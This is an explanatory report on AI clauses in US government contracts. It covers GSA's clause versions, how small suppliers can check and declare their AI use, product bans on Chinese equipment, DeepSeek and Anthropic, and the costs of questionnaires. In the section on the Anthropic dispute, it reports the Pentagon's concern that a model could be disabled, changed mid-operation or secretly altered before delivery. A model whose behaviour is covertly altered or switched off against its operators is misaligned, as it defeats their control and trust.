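A contractor within the clause must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee its subcontractors. The June draft had required due diligence over the four roles, which sounds less strict. American courts disagree on whether "best efforts" demands more than reasonable efforts, so a small firm cannot tell from the phrase how much checking is enough.

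The contractor shows that it has complied by passing the clause on, collecting attestations from subcontractors and documenting its checks. It can do all of this without seeing how a subcontractor treats the data, so the value of these records depends on how reliable the attestations are. A contractor that asks its hosting company where the agency's conversations are stored and who can open them will learn more than one that only collects a signature, though both might end up with similar records.

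The contractor must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. The March draft set the same deadline for reporting any "confirmed or suspected" security incident and required daily updates until it was resolved. A duty to report violations can cover conduct that is not a security incident, such as using the government's data for a purpose the contract forbids. If the violation happens at a subcontractor, the contractor depends on that firm to recognise and report it, so a sensible subcontract would set a deadline shorter than 72 hours.

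The contractor also has seven days to tell the government if the LLM materially changes in a way that increases bias, weakens its safeguards or makes its answers less accurate. The government may suspend use of the LLM at any time, whereas the June version allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. GSA did cap the contractor's liability for decommissioning the system at 25% of the order if the government ends the order because of the contractor's failure.

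The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. A small reseller of AI software would therefore owe the agency what the clause requires, even though the software's maker may owe the reseller only what is in its standard terms.

### In force before the rulemaking

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from its own regulations that takes effect without formal rulemaking. Memo RGO-2026-01 (July edition, Koses 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*) contains the rules for these deviations. Contracting officers may use new language immediately and must use it in new solicitations from its effective date. They may also add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something of value in return. A deviation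 stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations.

Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is supposed to follow. According to Will, GSA had announced no dates for it by early October. GSA also does not expect to publish line-by-line comparisons of its changes. The memo encourages people to use AI tools to compare the old and new language, so contractors without a lawyer may rely on those tools to work out what the clause requires.

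GSA planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts through Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6, 2026. Ramsden and Loring (2026) noted in June, in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, that Schedule holders would have 60 days to accept it. Because GSA had postponed the clause before, checking a contract for the number 552.239-7001 is more reliable than going by the announced date.

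### The two small firms under each version

Suppose the department in the earlier example orders its vehicles through GSA. The plating shop is still three contracts down, and its office manager uses the word processor's assistant only to tidy quotations that contain nothing from a customer. The translation bureau has its own Schedule contract and is translating a confidential manual for a federal agency. One of its translators pastes a chapter into an online tool that runs on an LLM.

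| Version | Plating shop | Translation bureau |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Probably outside, because the borrowed definition exempts word processors; the prime contractor might still ask about AI | Covered if GSA had added the clause to its Schedule contract: disclose the tool, use an American one and answer for its maker |
| June draft | Outside: the AI is embedded and no government data goes into it | Probably covered, unless the use counts as incidental |
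| Final clause | Outside: it handles no government data in an LLM and does no AI task | Probably outside, because the agency is buying translation; the contracting officer may decide otherwise |

All three versions give a sensible result for the shop, although in March the owner would have struggled to work out what it was. The final clause gives the least protection in the bureau's case, where the exposure is greatest. The chapter leaves the bureau's control whichever version is in force. One could argue that an outside company's website is not among the bureau's "internal systems", but the clause would probably still not apply, because the agency is not buying an LLM. If the bureau gave the agency's staff a translation portal built on an LLM, the clause would apply, even if they used the portal only for canteen menus.

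Ordinary confidentiality terms may still prohibit the bureau from showing the manual to outsiders. But a translator in a hurry may not think of a translation tool as an outsider, and an AI clause is useful here mainly because it makes clear that the tool counts as one.

### What each trigger catches and misses

GSA's three versions contain four different triggers, and other buyers use the same ones. Each fails for a different kind of firm.

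| Trigger | Firms it catches needlessly | Risks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI in the work | A firm that uses AI only to correct the grammar of its progress reports | AI features that the firm does not know it has |
| Role in supplying the AI | A developer that never sees the buyer's data | A service firm that puts the buyer's data into somebody else's tool |
| The buyer's data enters an AI system | A firm whose email program summarises the buyer's delivery notices | Errors in AI-written work based on the supplier's own data |
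| AI is a material feature of the purchase | A seller whose AI product handles only trivial data | Leaks and errors behind an ordinary service |

The data trigger most closely matches the risk of a leak, but it does little about mistakes. If the plating shop let an AI tool write test reports from the shop's own measurements, a part with the wrong coating thickness could end up in a vehicle even though the tool had handled no government data. A buyer worried about that needs a term on checking the work, whatever the supplier used to produce it.

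Even the data trigger can be too wide. The Coalition for Government Procurement objected that "processed by" was ambiguous and could cover too much. An email program that summarises an agency's message would arguably count, like the spam filter under Lockheed Martin's ban. The Coalition also argued that the June draft still departed from normal commercial practice and would work against the administration's aim of getting agencies to adopt commercial AI.

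Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, accepted the data trigger but objected to the roles. Bruce Andrews, its head of external affairs, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA moved in this direction when it defined subcontractors by their handling of government data. The principle is sound for confidentiality, because a developer that never receives the data cannot leak it, but weaker for accuracy and bias, which depend a good deal on how the developer trained the model.

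The best-known commenters had an obvious interest in a narrower clause. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the June draft, and the associations represent firms that would bear the costs. They were also predicting those costs, since no version was yet in force. Readers can check their complaints about wording more easily, by applying "processed by" to an ordinary email program and seeing the problem. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports that some of them welcomed the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

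There is a good case for a clause that covers every supplier, even if it burdens many harmless firms. A narrower clause works only if suppliers know whether it applies to them, and a sizeable minority of employers cannot say whether they use AI. A clause that covers everyone at least reaches the translator with the confidential manual.

Much of the trouble with the March draft came from the duties GSA attached to the wide trigger. A contractor that used one online tool had to disclose it, make sure it was American, give notice before changing providers and take responsibility for its maker. GSA could have put a single sentence in every contract forbidding the supplier to enter the government's confidential data into outside AI tools without permission, and applied the duties about models only to firms that sell them. The plating shop would then have carried on as before, while the bureau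 would have had to change what its translators do.

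## Finding out and declaring whether the firm uses AI

A supplier that receives an AI clause often has to say whether it uses AI in the work before it changes anything. The answer is easy to get wrong, because AI features arrive in software updates and employees use tools their employer never bought. A careful firm reads the clause's definition, lists its software, asks its staff and suppliers, records the search, and signs a statement that covers only what it searched.

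### Reading the question

A firm starts with the definition of AI because it determines what to look for. A spam filter counts as AI under Lockheed Martin's terms, while GSA's March draft probably left out the assistant in a common word processor. The rest of the clause or question matters just as much because it determines which of the firm's activities count. "In performance of this contract" leaves out the firm's own advertising, but "does your company use AI" covers everything anyone does there.

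Some questions have no clear meaning. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's alert about certificates that defence suppliers had to sign, describes checkbox wording so loose that a contractor could arguably tick either box. A supplier facing such a question can ask the buyer in writing what it means, or note its own interpretation beside the tick.

### Listing the software

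Invoices and card statements show which software the firm pays for. Free programs don't appear there, so someone also has to check each computer and work phone, including the browser extensions, and the software that runs production machines. That person looks for AI features in every program's settings, since makers often switch them on by default. The firm's list should give each AI feature, whether it is on, who uses it and what customer information can reach it.

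*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, published in March by the law firm Burr & Forman, advised GSA's contractors to inventory every AI system used in the work, including embedded tools. It added that some systems choose a language model automatically. The same assistant may therefore send consecutive requests to different companies' models. This doesn't change a firm's answer when it is asked whether it uses AI at all, but it can when a clause bans one company's products.

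### Asking the staff

Surveys of employees suggest that a firm's records miss much of its staff's AI use. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had done so in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 57% said they had hidden their use or presented AI output as their own. In a survey of about 2,000 British employees that Microsoft commissioned later that year, 71% said they had used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells employers AI tools they can approve instead. Neither survey shows how common unapproved or hidden use is in a firm of eight people.

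The Census Bureau's figures are much lower, but they count firms while these surveys count people, so the two are not directly comparable. Someone filling in a business survey also cannot report AI use they don't know about, and neither can someone signing an AI declaration.

The way the firm asks can narrow the gap. A translator may think of an online translation tool as a dictionary and sincerely say that she doesn't use AI. "Which websites have you pasted customers' text into this month?" is a better question because it doesn't require her to know what counts as AI. She is also more likely to answer honestly if the owner has promised not to punish anyone for past use.

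### Suppliers, the record and the signature

The next step is to check the firm's own suppliers. Software makers often publish lists of the outside companies that process their customers' data, and these lists may name the AI company behind a feature. The firm needs to send the buyer's question, word for word, to any freelancers and subcontractors who do part of the work, because rewording it may change its meaning. If a supplier doesn't reply, the firm should record the answer as "unknown".

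The record can fit on one page that lists the date, the wording of the question, the programs and people the firm checked, the replies from suppliers, and anything the firm did not check. If AI use comes to light later, the page shows that the firm made an effort. It also saves work when the next customer asks.

The statement should then match the record. "We do not use AI" covers every employee's phone, every freelancer and every software update next month. A safer version might read, "On 3 December we checked our office computers and asked everyone working on this order. We found no AI in the plating, inspection or test records." Mayer Brown similarly advises contractors to state which contracts and systems they reviewed and any assumptions they made, and to avoid certifying more than they have verified. A false statement to the government can bring serious liability. A narrow statement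 is also more useful to an honest buyer because it shows what nobody has checked.

### A needless yes and a false no

Suppose the machining company asks the plating shop, "Do you use AI in performing this order?" The shop's owner remembers that the office manager edits price quotations with the word processor's AI assistant, and ticks "yes" to be safe. The machining company then sends a questionnaire about training data, error rates and human oversight. The owner cannot answer it, and the order is delayed while the two firms discuss the assistant.

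The "yes" was unnecessary because the manager used the assistant on a quotation, before there was an order, and put no customer information into it. A proper search would have spent less time on the quotation and more on the shop floor. If the coating-thickness gauge's software used AI to discard readings that looked like errors, the customer would have a good reason to know. An automatic "yes" about the word processor could hide the gauge's use of AI, because the follow-up questions would all be about the word processor.

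If the question had been "Does your company use AI?", the only true answer would have been "yes", and the buyer would have caused the waste.

The translation bureau receives the same question about a confidential manual. The owner, who has never bought an AI tool, checks the invoices and asks her two senior translators whether they use AI. Both say no, and she signs. But a third translator, short of time, has pasted a chapter into a free AI website. The owner's answer is false, though given in good faith, and it may leave the buyer worse off than silence would have, because the buyer now stops asking when it might otherwise have asked again or sent the manual elsewhere.

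### When a clause bans one product

A general question about AI may let a firm leave out incidental or immaterial use, but a ban on a named product usually covers even trivial use, so the firm has to search for it. The American model for such bans is Section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019, which targets telecoms and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies.

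Section 889 stops the government from buying the equipment. Since August 2020, it has also stopped the government from contracting with a firm that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential component of any system, even if that use has nothing to do with the contract. A translation bureau with a banned camera system in its car park could lose its federal work. But the original clause did not require contractors to pass this second ban down to their subcontractors, so a plating shop three contracts away could keep its banned cameras as long as it supplied no banned equipment.

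Before declaring that it does not use the equipment, a firm has to make a reasonable inquiry, which means looking for information it already has about who made its equipment. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the inquiry "does not need to include an internal or third-party audit". A small firm can check its purchase records and the labels on its routers and cameras, then sign the declaration.

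When the government issued the rule on use in July 2020, it estimated that complying with even this modest standard would cost contractors more than $10 billion in the first year and about $2 billion a year after that. Nobody has established what firms actually spent, but the estimates show that the government knew it was asking many firms to search for something most of them did not have.

In June 2026 the government proposed applying the reasonable-inquiry standard to all its supply-chain bans, with a single 72-hour deadline for reporting violations. According to Cassidy and colleagues, the proposal also makes clear that an employee's use of personal equipment does not count as the contractor's use under Section 889. That is sensible for telecoms hardware, since a translator's own Huawei phone does not receive the customer's manual, but the translator might enter the manual into an AI app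 on that phone. An AI clause that copied this exemption would miss much of the AI use that employers don't know about.

Reasonable inquiry also works better for hardware than for AI. A camera has a label and usually an invoice, but a free website has neither and may not name the model behind it. If the bureau's owner searches only her records, she could meet the standard and still miss the pasted chapter. The standard would then protect her but not the buyer.

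### Exclusion orders and the ban on DeepSeek

Section 889 names the companies it covers in the statute, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets officials add names later. The homeland security secretary, the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence can each order agencies to exclude a supplier or remove its products, and contract clauses extend these orders to contractors. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2023), those clauses have applied to new solicitations since December 4, 2023. A contractor must watch for new orders, make a reasonable inquiry, report any banned use within three business days and plan how to deal with it. Subcontractors also have duties under the clause.

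The clause *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders—Prohibition* (2023) covers software and services that include "embedded or incidental information technology", so embedded AI has no general exemption. If an order banned a company's AI model, the ban could also cover a word processor that ran on that model.

Suppliers may have trouble finding this clause in their contracts because the overhaul of the federal acquisition rules changed the clause numbers. Previously, 52.204-29 contained the firm's statement about exclusion orders and 52.204-30 contained the prohibition itself. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists 52.240-90 as its replacement for statements and 52.240-91 for prohibitions, and both also cover Section 889. The June proposal would put the prohibitions in 52.240-3. Existing contracts can keep the old numbers, so a firm should search for every number listed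 here.

Congress prohibited contractors from using AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek to perform Department of Defense contracts (text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The ban also covers successor models, and AI from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, or from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20% stake. The department can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as research or testing.

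For other Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean developers, the section requires only that the department consider issuing guidance against AI it judges risky. Contractors have to avoid that AI only if the department issues the guidance. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists both groups under banned AI, so a firm relying on it might remove tools that the law still allows.

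The section does not mention subcontractors, but Freshfields expects buyers to make downstream suppliers certify compliance anyway. This is harder to certify than it looks, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and the ban depends on who developed the AI, with no exception for a copy on an American server. The bureau's translator may have used a website with an American name and address that runs a DeepSeek model. If she did, and the manual was for a Pentagon contract, she used banned AI in the work, even though she pasted text only once. She might not know the site runs DeepSeek, so the owner might not find out by asking whether anyone uses it.

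### What the Pentagon's suppliers had to search for

The largest search of this kind so far concerned Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and had supplied the US military since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

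Read literally, the announcement would have stopped the plating shop from subscribing to Claude for any purpose. The formal designation of March 3 was narrower and rested on two statutes: Section 3252 of the laws governing the military, which concerns national security systems such as those used for intelligence or weapons, and Section 4713, part of the 2018 supply-chain act. A few days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a memo ordering Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days, by early September. The memo also applied the prohibition to all contracts with defence suppliers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

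In court, the government's lawyers described a narrower reach than the announcement had. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under Section 3252, they could even use it on a general licence to write software for one of the Pentagon's national security systems. A supplier who had read only the announcement would have searched the whole business for uses of Claude, while one who had followed the hearings might have searched a few contracts.

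Most suppliers learned what to search for from their customers. By July, Mayer Brown reported, agencies and prime contractors were sending out requests that differed in scope, deadline and wording, sometimes from offices within the same agency. Some asked only whether the firm used Anthropic's products in a particular contract. Others, especially those that prime contractors sent to subcontractors, asked:

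- whether the firm used Anthropic's products, models or programming interfaces;
- whether anything it delivered contained or depended on them;
- whether any subcontractor or lower-tier vendor used them in the work;
- whether the firm planned to adopt them;
- whether it could remove them completely, and by when.

Several prime contractors wrote their own certificates. One required the subcontractor to certify either that a "comprehensive audit" of its internal systems and lower-tier vendors had found no Anthropic products, or that the audit had found some and the subcontractor would remove them by a fixed date. The exclusion-order clause requires a reasonable inquiry, so a prime contractor could demand far more of a small supplier than the clause required of the prime contractor. Some requests also went to firms whose contracts did not contain the relevant clause.

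It was unclear whether the older clauses covered this designation. Mayer Brown treated them as the way the Section 4713 ban reached contractors, but said only that the ban "may" trigger the clauses' duties. Cassidy and colleagues report that the June proposal would prohibit products excluded by a single agency's "covered procurement actions", the type of action Section 4713 authorises, and that it lists these separately from exclusion orders. The separate listing suggests that the older wording may not have covered them. A subcontractor could reasonably ask its customer which clause required the certificate.

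### The two sides and the two courts

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. In a memo quoted in the California order, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He argued that the company's restrictions would give it an "operational veto" over decisions that belonged to the military, and that its public statements during the negotiations had made it hard to trust. The government later added that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery, regardless of the contract's terms.

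Anthropic replied that its restrictions were only contract terms, which it had no technical means to enforce, because once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and thought existing law did not address the surveillance that AI made possible. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It saw the designation as punishment for speaking publicly, imposed under laws that Congress wrote against hostile actors.

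The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. It found that Section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, and that an open disagreement over contract terms was nothing like that. It also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. The government had already conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

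The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under Section 4713 on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk in the use of Claude in its information systems "by the Department or its contractors", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. The majority did not think Section 4713 required a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

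On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

| Ban | Use that counts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889, Chinese telecoms equipment | Use anywhere in the contractor's business, if it is a substantial or essential component of a system | In force |
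| Section 1532, DeepSeek | Any use in performing a Pentagon contract | In force |
| Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic | Any commercial activity with the company | Held unlawful; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Section 3252, Anthropic | Supplying its products for national security systems | Held unlawful |
| Section 4713, Anthropic | Use in Pentagon work that the designation covers | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

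Suppliers still cannot use Claude in covered Pentagon work, but the ban does not cover their work for other customers or their own business. Michael's memo was about a model failing or changing during a military operation. If that concern is valid, it is a reason to remove Claude from systems that support such operations. Removing Claude from a plating shop's quotation work would not reduce that danger, yet a prime contractor's audit certificate covered both uses.

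### What the two firms could sign

Suppose the machining company sends the plating shop the certificate with two options. One is to certify that an audit found no use of Anthropic's products. The owner has never bought anything from Anthropic, but can't truthfully certify this because the shop hasn't done an audit. The shop may also have used Claude through Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which has offered Anthropic's models since September 2025. If the shop uses Copilot, a quotation may have passed through Claude. The other option would commit the shop to removing a feature that the surviving ban probably doesn't cover, because nobody uses it for the Pentagon order.

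The shop can answer accurately by sending a short letter instead of ticking either option. The letter could say that the shop has found no Anthropic products in the plating, inspection or records for this order, that its word processor's assistant may use Anthropic's models, and that the office uses the assistant only for the shop's own quotations. The machining company may insist on its form because letters are harder to process than ticks. If it does, the shop can ask for the clause behind the form before it signs or removes anything.

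The bureau's search is harder because the chapter its translator pasted into a website was part of the work. The owner needs to find out which website it was and which model it ran on that day. If the model was Claude and the manual belonged to a covered Pentagon contract, answering "no" would be false, and the three-day reporting deadline might apply. If the website's operator won't name the model, the owner should report that the chapter was pasted and list the model as unknown. The owner needs to tell the customer whichever model it was, because the confidential chapter has already left the bureau.

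## What a firm that uses little AI can do, and what it costs

Once a supplier knows where it uses AI, it can decide how to respond to the buyer's terms. It can sign them, ask for an exemption, propose a narrower definition, offer a statement of present fact instead of a warranty, charge for the extra work, or turn the order down.

Signing is reasonable if the firm already does what the clause requires or can easily start. The plating shop can accept Lockheed Martin's ban on entering its information into AI tools, because negotiating would take longer than complying. The translation bureau should not sign the same ban while its translators are pasting chapters into a free website, because it would be in breach from the first day.

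### Changing the terms

An exemption makes sense when the firm cannot perform a duty. The plating shop, for example, cannot report error rates for the AI assistant in its word processor, and the buyer loses nothing by dropping the requirement. A buyer will more readily confirm by email that a duty does not apply than rewrite its contract exhibit, which may involve its lawyers. The email has to come from someone with authority to change the contract.

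A narrower definition helps when the clause covers ordinary software. Access * Ability's *Restricting Vendor Use of AI in Client Engagements* (2026), a newsletter article with sample terms for buyers, would permit spelling and grammar checkers that run locally and send no confidential information to third parties. Any other embedded AI feature would need the client's written approval, even if the software's maker had switched it on by default. The shop's assistant probably runs on its maker's servers, so it would still need that approval.

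The shop could propose that the ban cover only AI tools that receive the customer's information, so the manager could still use AI to tidy a price quotation. The definition should also cover the coating-thickness gauge if its software uses AI to discard readings, even though the gauge receives no customer information.

The supplier can offer a dated statement of what its search found, and promise to tell the buyer if the answer changes, instead of warranting that the work involves no AI. Access * Ability calls for suppliers to repeat their warranty at each delivery, and a supplier could offer to repeat its dated statement at the same points. The statement gives the buyer less protection, because a buyer can usually claim for a broken warranty even if the supplier was careful. A buyer with a lot to lose may therefore refuse.

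Some buyers' demands make sense only when the supplier sells AI. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers of such suppliers to seek uncapped indemnities and warranties that the tool's output is accurate. The article adds that a seller's refusal to cover inaccurate output can lead to a discussion about human review. The bureau could likewise refuse to guarantee a machine's accuracy and offer to have a named translator check every page. That may protect the buyer better than an indemnity, because the translator can catch mistakes before delivery, while a firm of eight people may be unable to pay for them afterwards.

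If a firm charges for complying with a clause, the buyer who imposed it can see what it costs. Access * Ability tells buyers to expect higher quotes for work done without AI, and warns that "pretending otherwise creates pressure on the vendor to cheat." The bureau could quote one price for translation with an approved tool and another for translation entirely by hand. The plating shop could charge only for the paperwork, because the ban doesn't change how it plates brackets.

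A firm is right to decline when it would have to sign something false, or when the possible liability is far larger than the profit on the order. A bureau that would earn €500 from a leaflet has little reason to accept unlimited liability for it.

### When a small supplier can negotiate

A supplier's bargaining power depends mostly on how hard it is to replace. The machining company has a reason to listen to its plater if it would have to test and approve a new one before shipping another bracket, but if five other shops are already approved, it can send the order to one of them. A supplier also has more power during a contract, when the buyer normally needs its agreement to add an AI clause, than when bidding for new work, when it can only accept the terms or decline the work.

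A cost study published by EFRAG (2024), the body that drafts the EU's sustainability reporting standards, estimates that small and medium-sized firms provide about 24% of large companies' inputs but get only about 12% of their own turnover from those sales. But the 12% average includes shops and builders that sell mainly to the public, and a plating shop may get most of its income from two or three industrial customers.

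The shop's customer, the machining company, may also have little bargaining power. It received the clause from the prime contractor and may be unable to change it, even if its owner is sympathetic. It can still accept a covering letter, a dated statement or an answer in the shop's own format, and a supplier with little bargaining power should ask for these first. A buyer will usually change the price, the definition or the indemnity only if it needs that particular supplier.

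### Controls that fit the exposure

The bureau can leak a confidential manual, and it can deliver a wrong translation. It needs different controls for each.

To guard against leaks, the owner can choose one translation tool and pay for an account whose terms forbid the provider to train on customers' text and require it to delete the text promptly. She then needs a rule that customers' text may go only into that tool, and that text from a customer who bans AI may not go into any AI tool. Each job sheet can state whether the tool is allowed. She needs both the tool and the rule because translators on a deadline will be tempted to go back to the free website if they have no approved tool, and without the rule they may use the approved tool on a manual whose owner has forbidden it. Freelancers need the same account and the same rule.

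To catch errors, a translator has to compare the output with the original, paying particular attention to numbers, units and negatives. A machine translation can drop the "not" from a safety instruction and still read fluently. This is the expensive control. At an illustrative five minutes a page, checking a 200-page manual takes nearly 17 hours, which the bureau has to include in its price.

The plating shop may need only one software setting and one named person. The setting turns off the word processor's assistant, or at least keeps it out of the folders of customers' drawings. The named person, probably the office manager, checks the setting after major updates, and colleagues check with them before trying a new tool. If the gauge does use AI, the shop should also keep the raw readings so an inspector can see what the software discarded.

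Buyers often ask for an AI policy, an ethics statement and a training record, but typical versions of these would change nothing in either firm. The shop could download a ten-page policy and leave its AI assistant switched on. A translator could read that the bureau values fairness and transparency without learning which website to avoid. She could also attend a training course and still have no approved tool to use.

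Written AI policies are more useful in a large company, where the person who decides which tools are safe may never meet the people who use them. In a firm of eight, the owner can tell everyone directly. A policy does help if it states the actual rule and names the approved tool, but that takes only half a page, and some buyers ask for much more in their questionnaires.

### The same questions, 12 times a year

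Suppose, for illustration, that each of the plating shop's 12 customers sends a questionnaire about AI once a year, with 40 questions that take ten minutes each. The customers ask about much the same things in different words. The shop can answer each questionnaire from scratch, or it can write one standard answer sheet and spend half an hour per customer checking that it is current and answering any unusual questions.

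| | Separate answers | One standard sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the sheet | none | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Time for each customer | 6 hours 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time for 12 customers | 80 hours | 6 hours |
| Total for the year | 80 hours | 12 hours 40 minutes |

Eighty hours is a tiny share of the time that 30 employees work in a year, but the office manager would probably do all of the work and lose two full weeks. The saving shrinks if half of the customers insist on their own forms and the manager answers those from scratch, which raises the total to about 50 hours.

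Measured costs for small suppliers are hard to find, and most published figures are estimates about other subjects. Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) puts the time for one security questionnaire at 5 to 15 hours, so the 6 hours 40 minutes assumed here is near the low end. In ACC's *Reasonableness of shared assessment questionnaires*, a collection of advice among in-house lawyers, one lawyer describes a much longer one, a customer's spreadsheet of about 1,400 questions that had occupied several employees for days. At ten minutes a question, it would take 233 hours. Small firms without the expertise may have to pay someone else to do the work. The trade publication ChannelPro Network quotes one IT provider who charges $750 an hour to complete security questionnaires.

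The EFRAG study estimated the cost of a single standard sustainability report that a small firm could give to all its banks and customers. The basic version would cost firms with fewer than 20 employees a few thousand euros a year, and the full version would cost larger ones up to €20,000. The report covers energy, pollution, accidents, pay and much else, so a sheet about AI should be far cheaper. The consultants expected small firms to lose money on the standard in the first year and gain after that, partly through better access to credit.

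EFRAG made those benefits conditional on online platforms that let many business partners see the same report. Its later survey found generally positive acceptance but too little training and too few tools, according to the accounting network BDO's *EFRAG progress report on VSME market acceptance*. For security questionnaires, ramimac's practitioner guide *Answering "Dumb Security Questionnaires"* recommends sending customers a prepared pack before they ask, but notes that the number of "standard" questionnaires grows every year. A supplier also has no way to make its customers accept its answers, however good they are.

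### The EU's limits on what large firms may ask

The European Union legally limits what companies can ask their suppliers about sustainability. Large companies there must report on their suppliers as well as themselves, and many passed the work on by sending their suppliers questionnaires. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), adopted in February, restricts such requests under two laws, one on sustainability reporting and the other on due diligence, which means looking for and dealing with harm to people and the environment.

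| | Reporting | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies it restricts | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | In general, more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| What they may require or request | From firms with up to 1,000 employees, nothing beyond a voluntary reporting standard | Only necessary information; from firms with fewer than 5,000 employees, only if they cannot reasonably get it another way |
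| When it applies | Financial years from January 1, 2027 | July 26, 2029 |

The reporting limit, known as the value chain cap, gives the smaller firm a right to refuse requests that go beyond the voluntary standard. A contract term that requires more than the standard is not binding, but the rest of the contract stands. A large company may still ask for more, but it must tell the supplier which questions exceed the standard and that the supplier may decline them. The supplier only has to declare its size to show that it is small enough.

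The standard is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Directive 2013/34/EU* (2026) and has been in force since September 24, according to XBRL's *Voluntary sustainability standard and value chain cap enter EU law*. It sets a lower cap for firms with ten or fewer employees and makes some of the harder environmental questions voluntary for them. If the two invented firms were in the EU, the lower cap would apply to the bureau and the ordinary cap to the plating shop.

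The Commission justifies the cap by arguing that smaller firms receive requests that are sometimes disproportionate and come in "differing, uncoordinated and overlapping questionnaires". A legal right also helps suppliers that are too weak to negotiate one. EFRAG (2025) published a forecast that simpler reporting standards, introduced alongside the cap, would save about €1.1 billion between 2027 and 2031 by reducing requests along supply chains. The consultants who produced the forecast surveyed and interviewed companies that must report, firms that check the reports and people who use the data, so it may be a poor guide to what small suppliers will save.

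The main objection is that less information can hide risk. The European Central Bank (ECB) criticised the plan to exempt most companies from reporting, warning that a lack of standardised data could mask climate-related financial risk, according to CeFPro Connect's *ECB warns EU rollbacks put climate oversight at risk* (2025). It was less critical of the cap itself. According to a summary by the training organisation CSE, the ECB accepted the aim of sparing small firms and wanted the law to make clear that companies could still collect data for risk management and due diligence. The European Banking Federation asked in a position paper (EBF (2025)) that the cap not affect contracts such as loan agreements.

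Lawmakers largely met these requests. The cap applies only to information that a company collects for its sustainability report, so a bank can still question a borrower about flood risk before it lends. This exception also weakens the protection, because a buyer can ask a supplier the same question for its own risk management, and the supplier will find it hard to prove that the answer is really for the report. *What Businesses and Investors Need to Know About the Omnibus 1*, by the public-interest law organisation Frank Bold, points to further uncertainty over emissions data and climate-risk information.

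The objection is stronger against the due-diligence limit. A company must first use information it can reasonably get to identify where in its supply chain serious harm is most likely, and it need not question suppliers anywhere else. According to the directive, a company that follows all the rules may still miss a harm, which then continues, and the company will not be penalized for this under the due-diligence law. A supplier that causes serious harm in an apparently safe industry could go unnoticed. But a company that sends the same long form to thousands of suppliers may miss the harm too, because the supplier fills in the form itself.

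Neither limit covers an AI questionnaire that a buyer sends to protect its own data, so the plating shop's 12 customers could keep sending all 40 questions. But the due-diligence approach would suit AI fairly well, because the buyer often knows much of a supplier's exposure before asking anything. A company that sends the bureau a confidential manual already knows that a leak would harm it, and it can ask which tools the translators use. A customer of the plating shop knows whether it has sent the shop a confidential drawing. If it hasn't, it could limit its questions to whether AI affects the coating or the inspection results.

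## What happens to the duty at each further tier

A supplier that has accepted an AI clause has to decide what to put in the contracts with its own suppliers. It may leave the clause out, copy it without understanding it, or widen it to be safe. A supplier at the next tier may also have enough bargaining power to refuse the clause.

### Omitted, copied, widened or stopped

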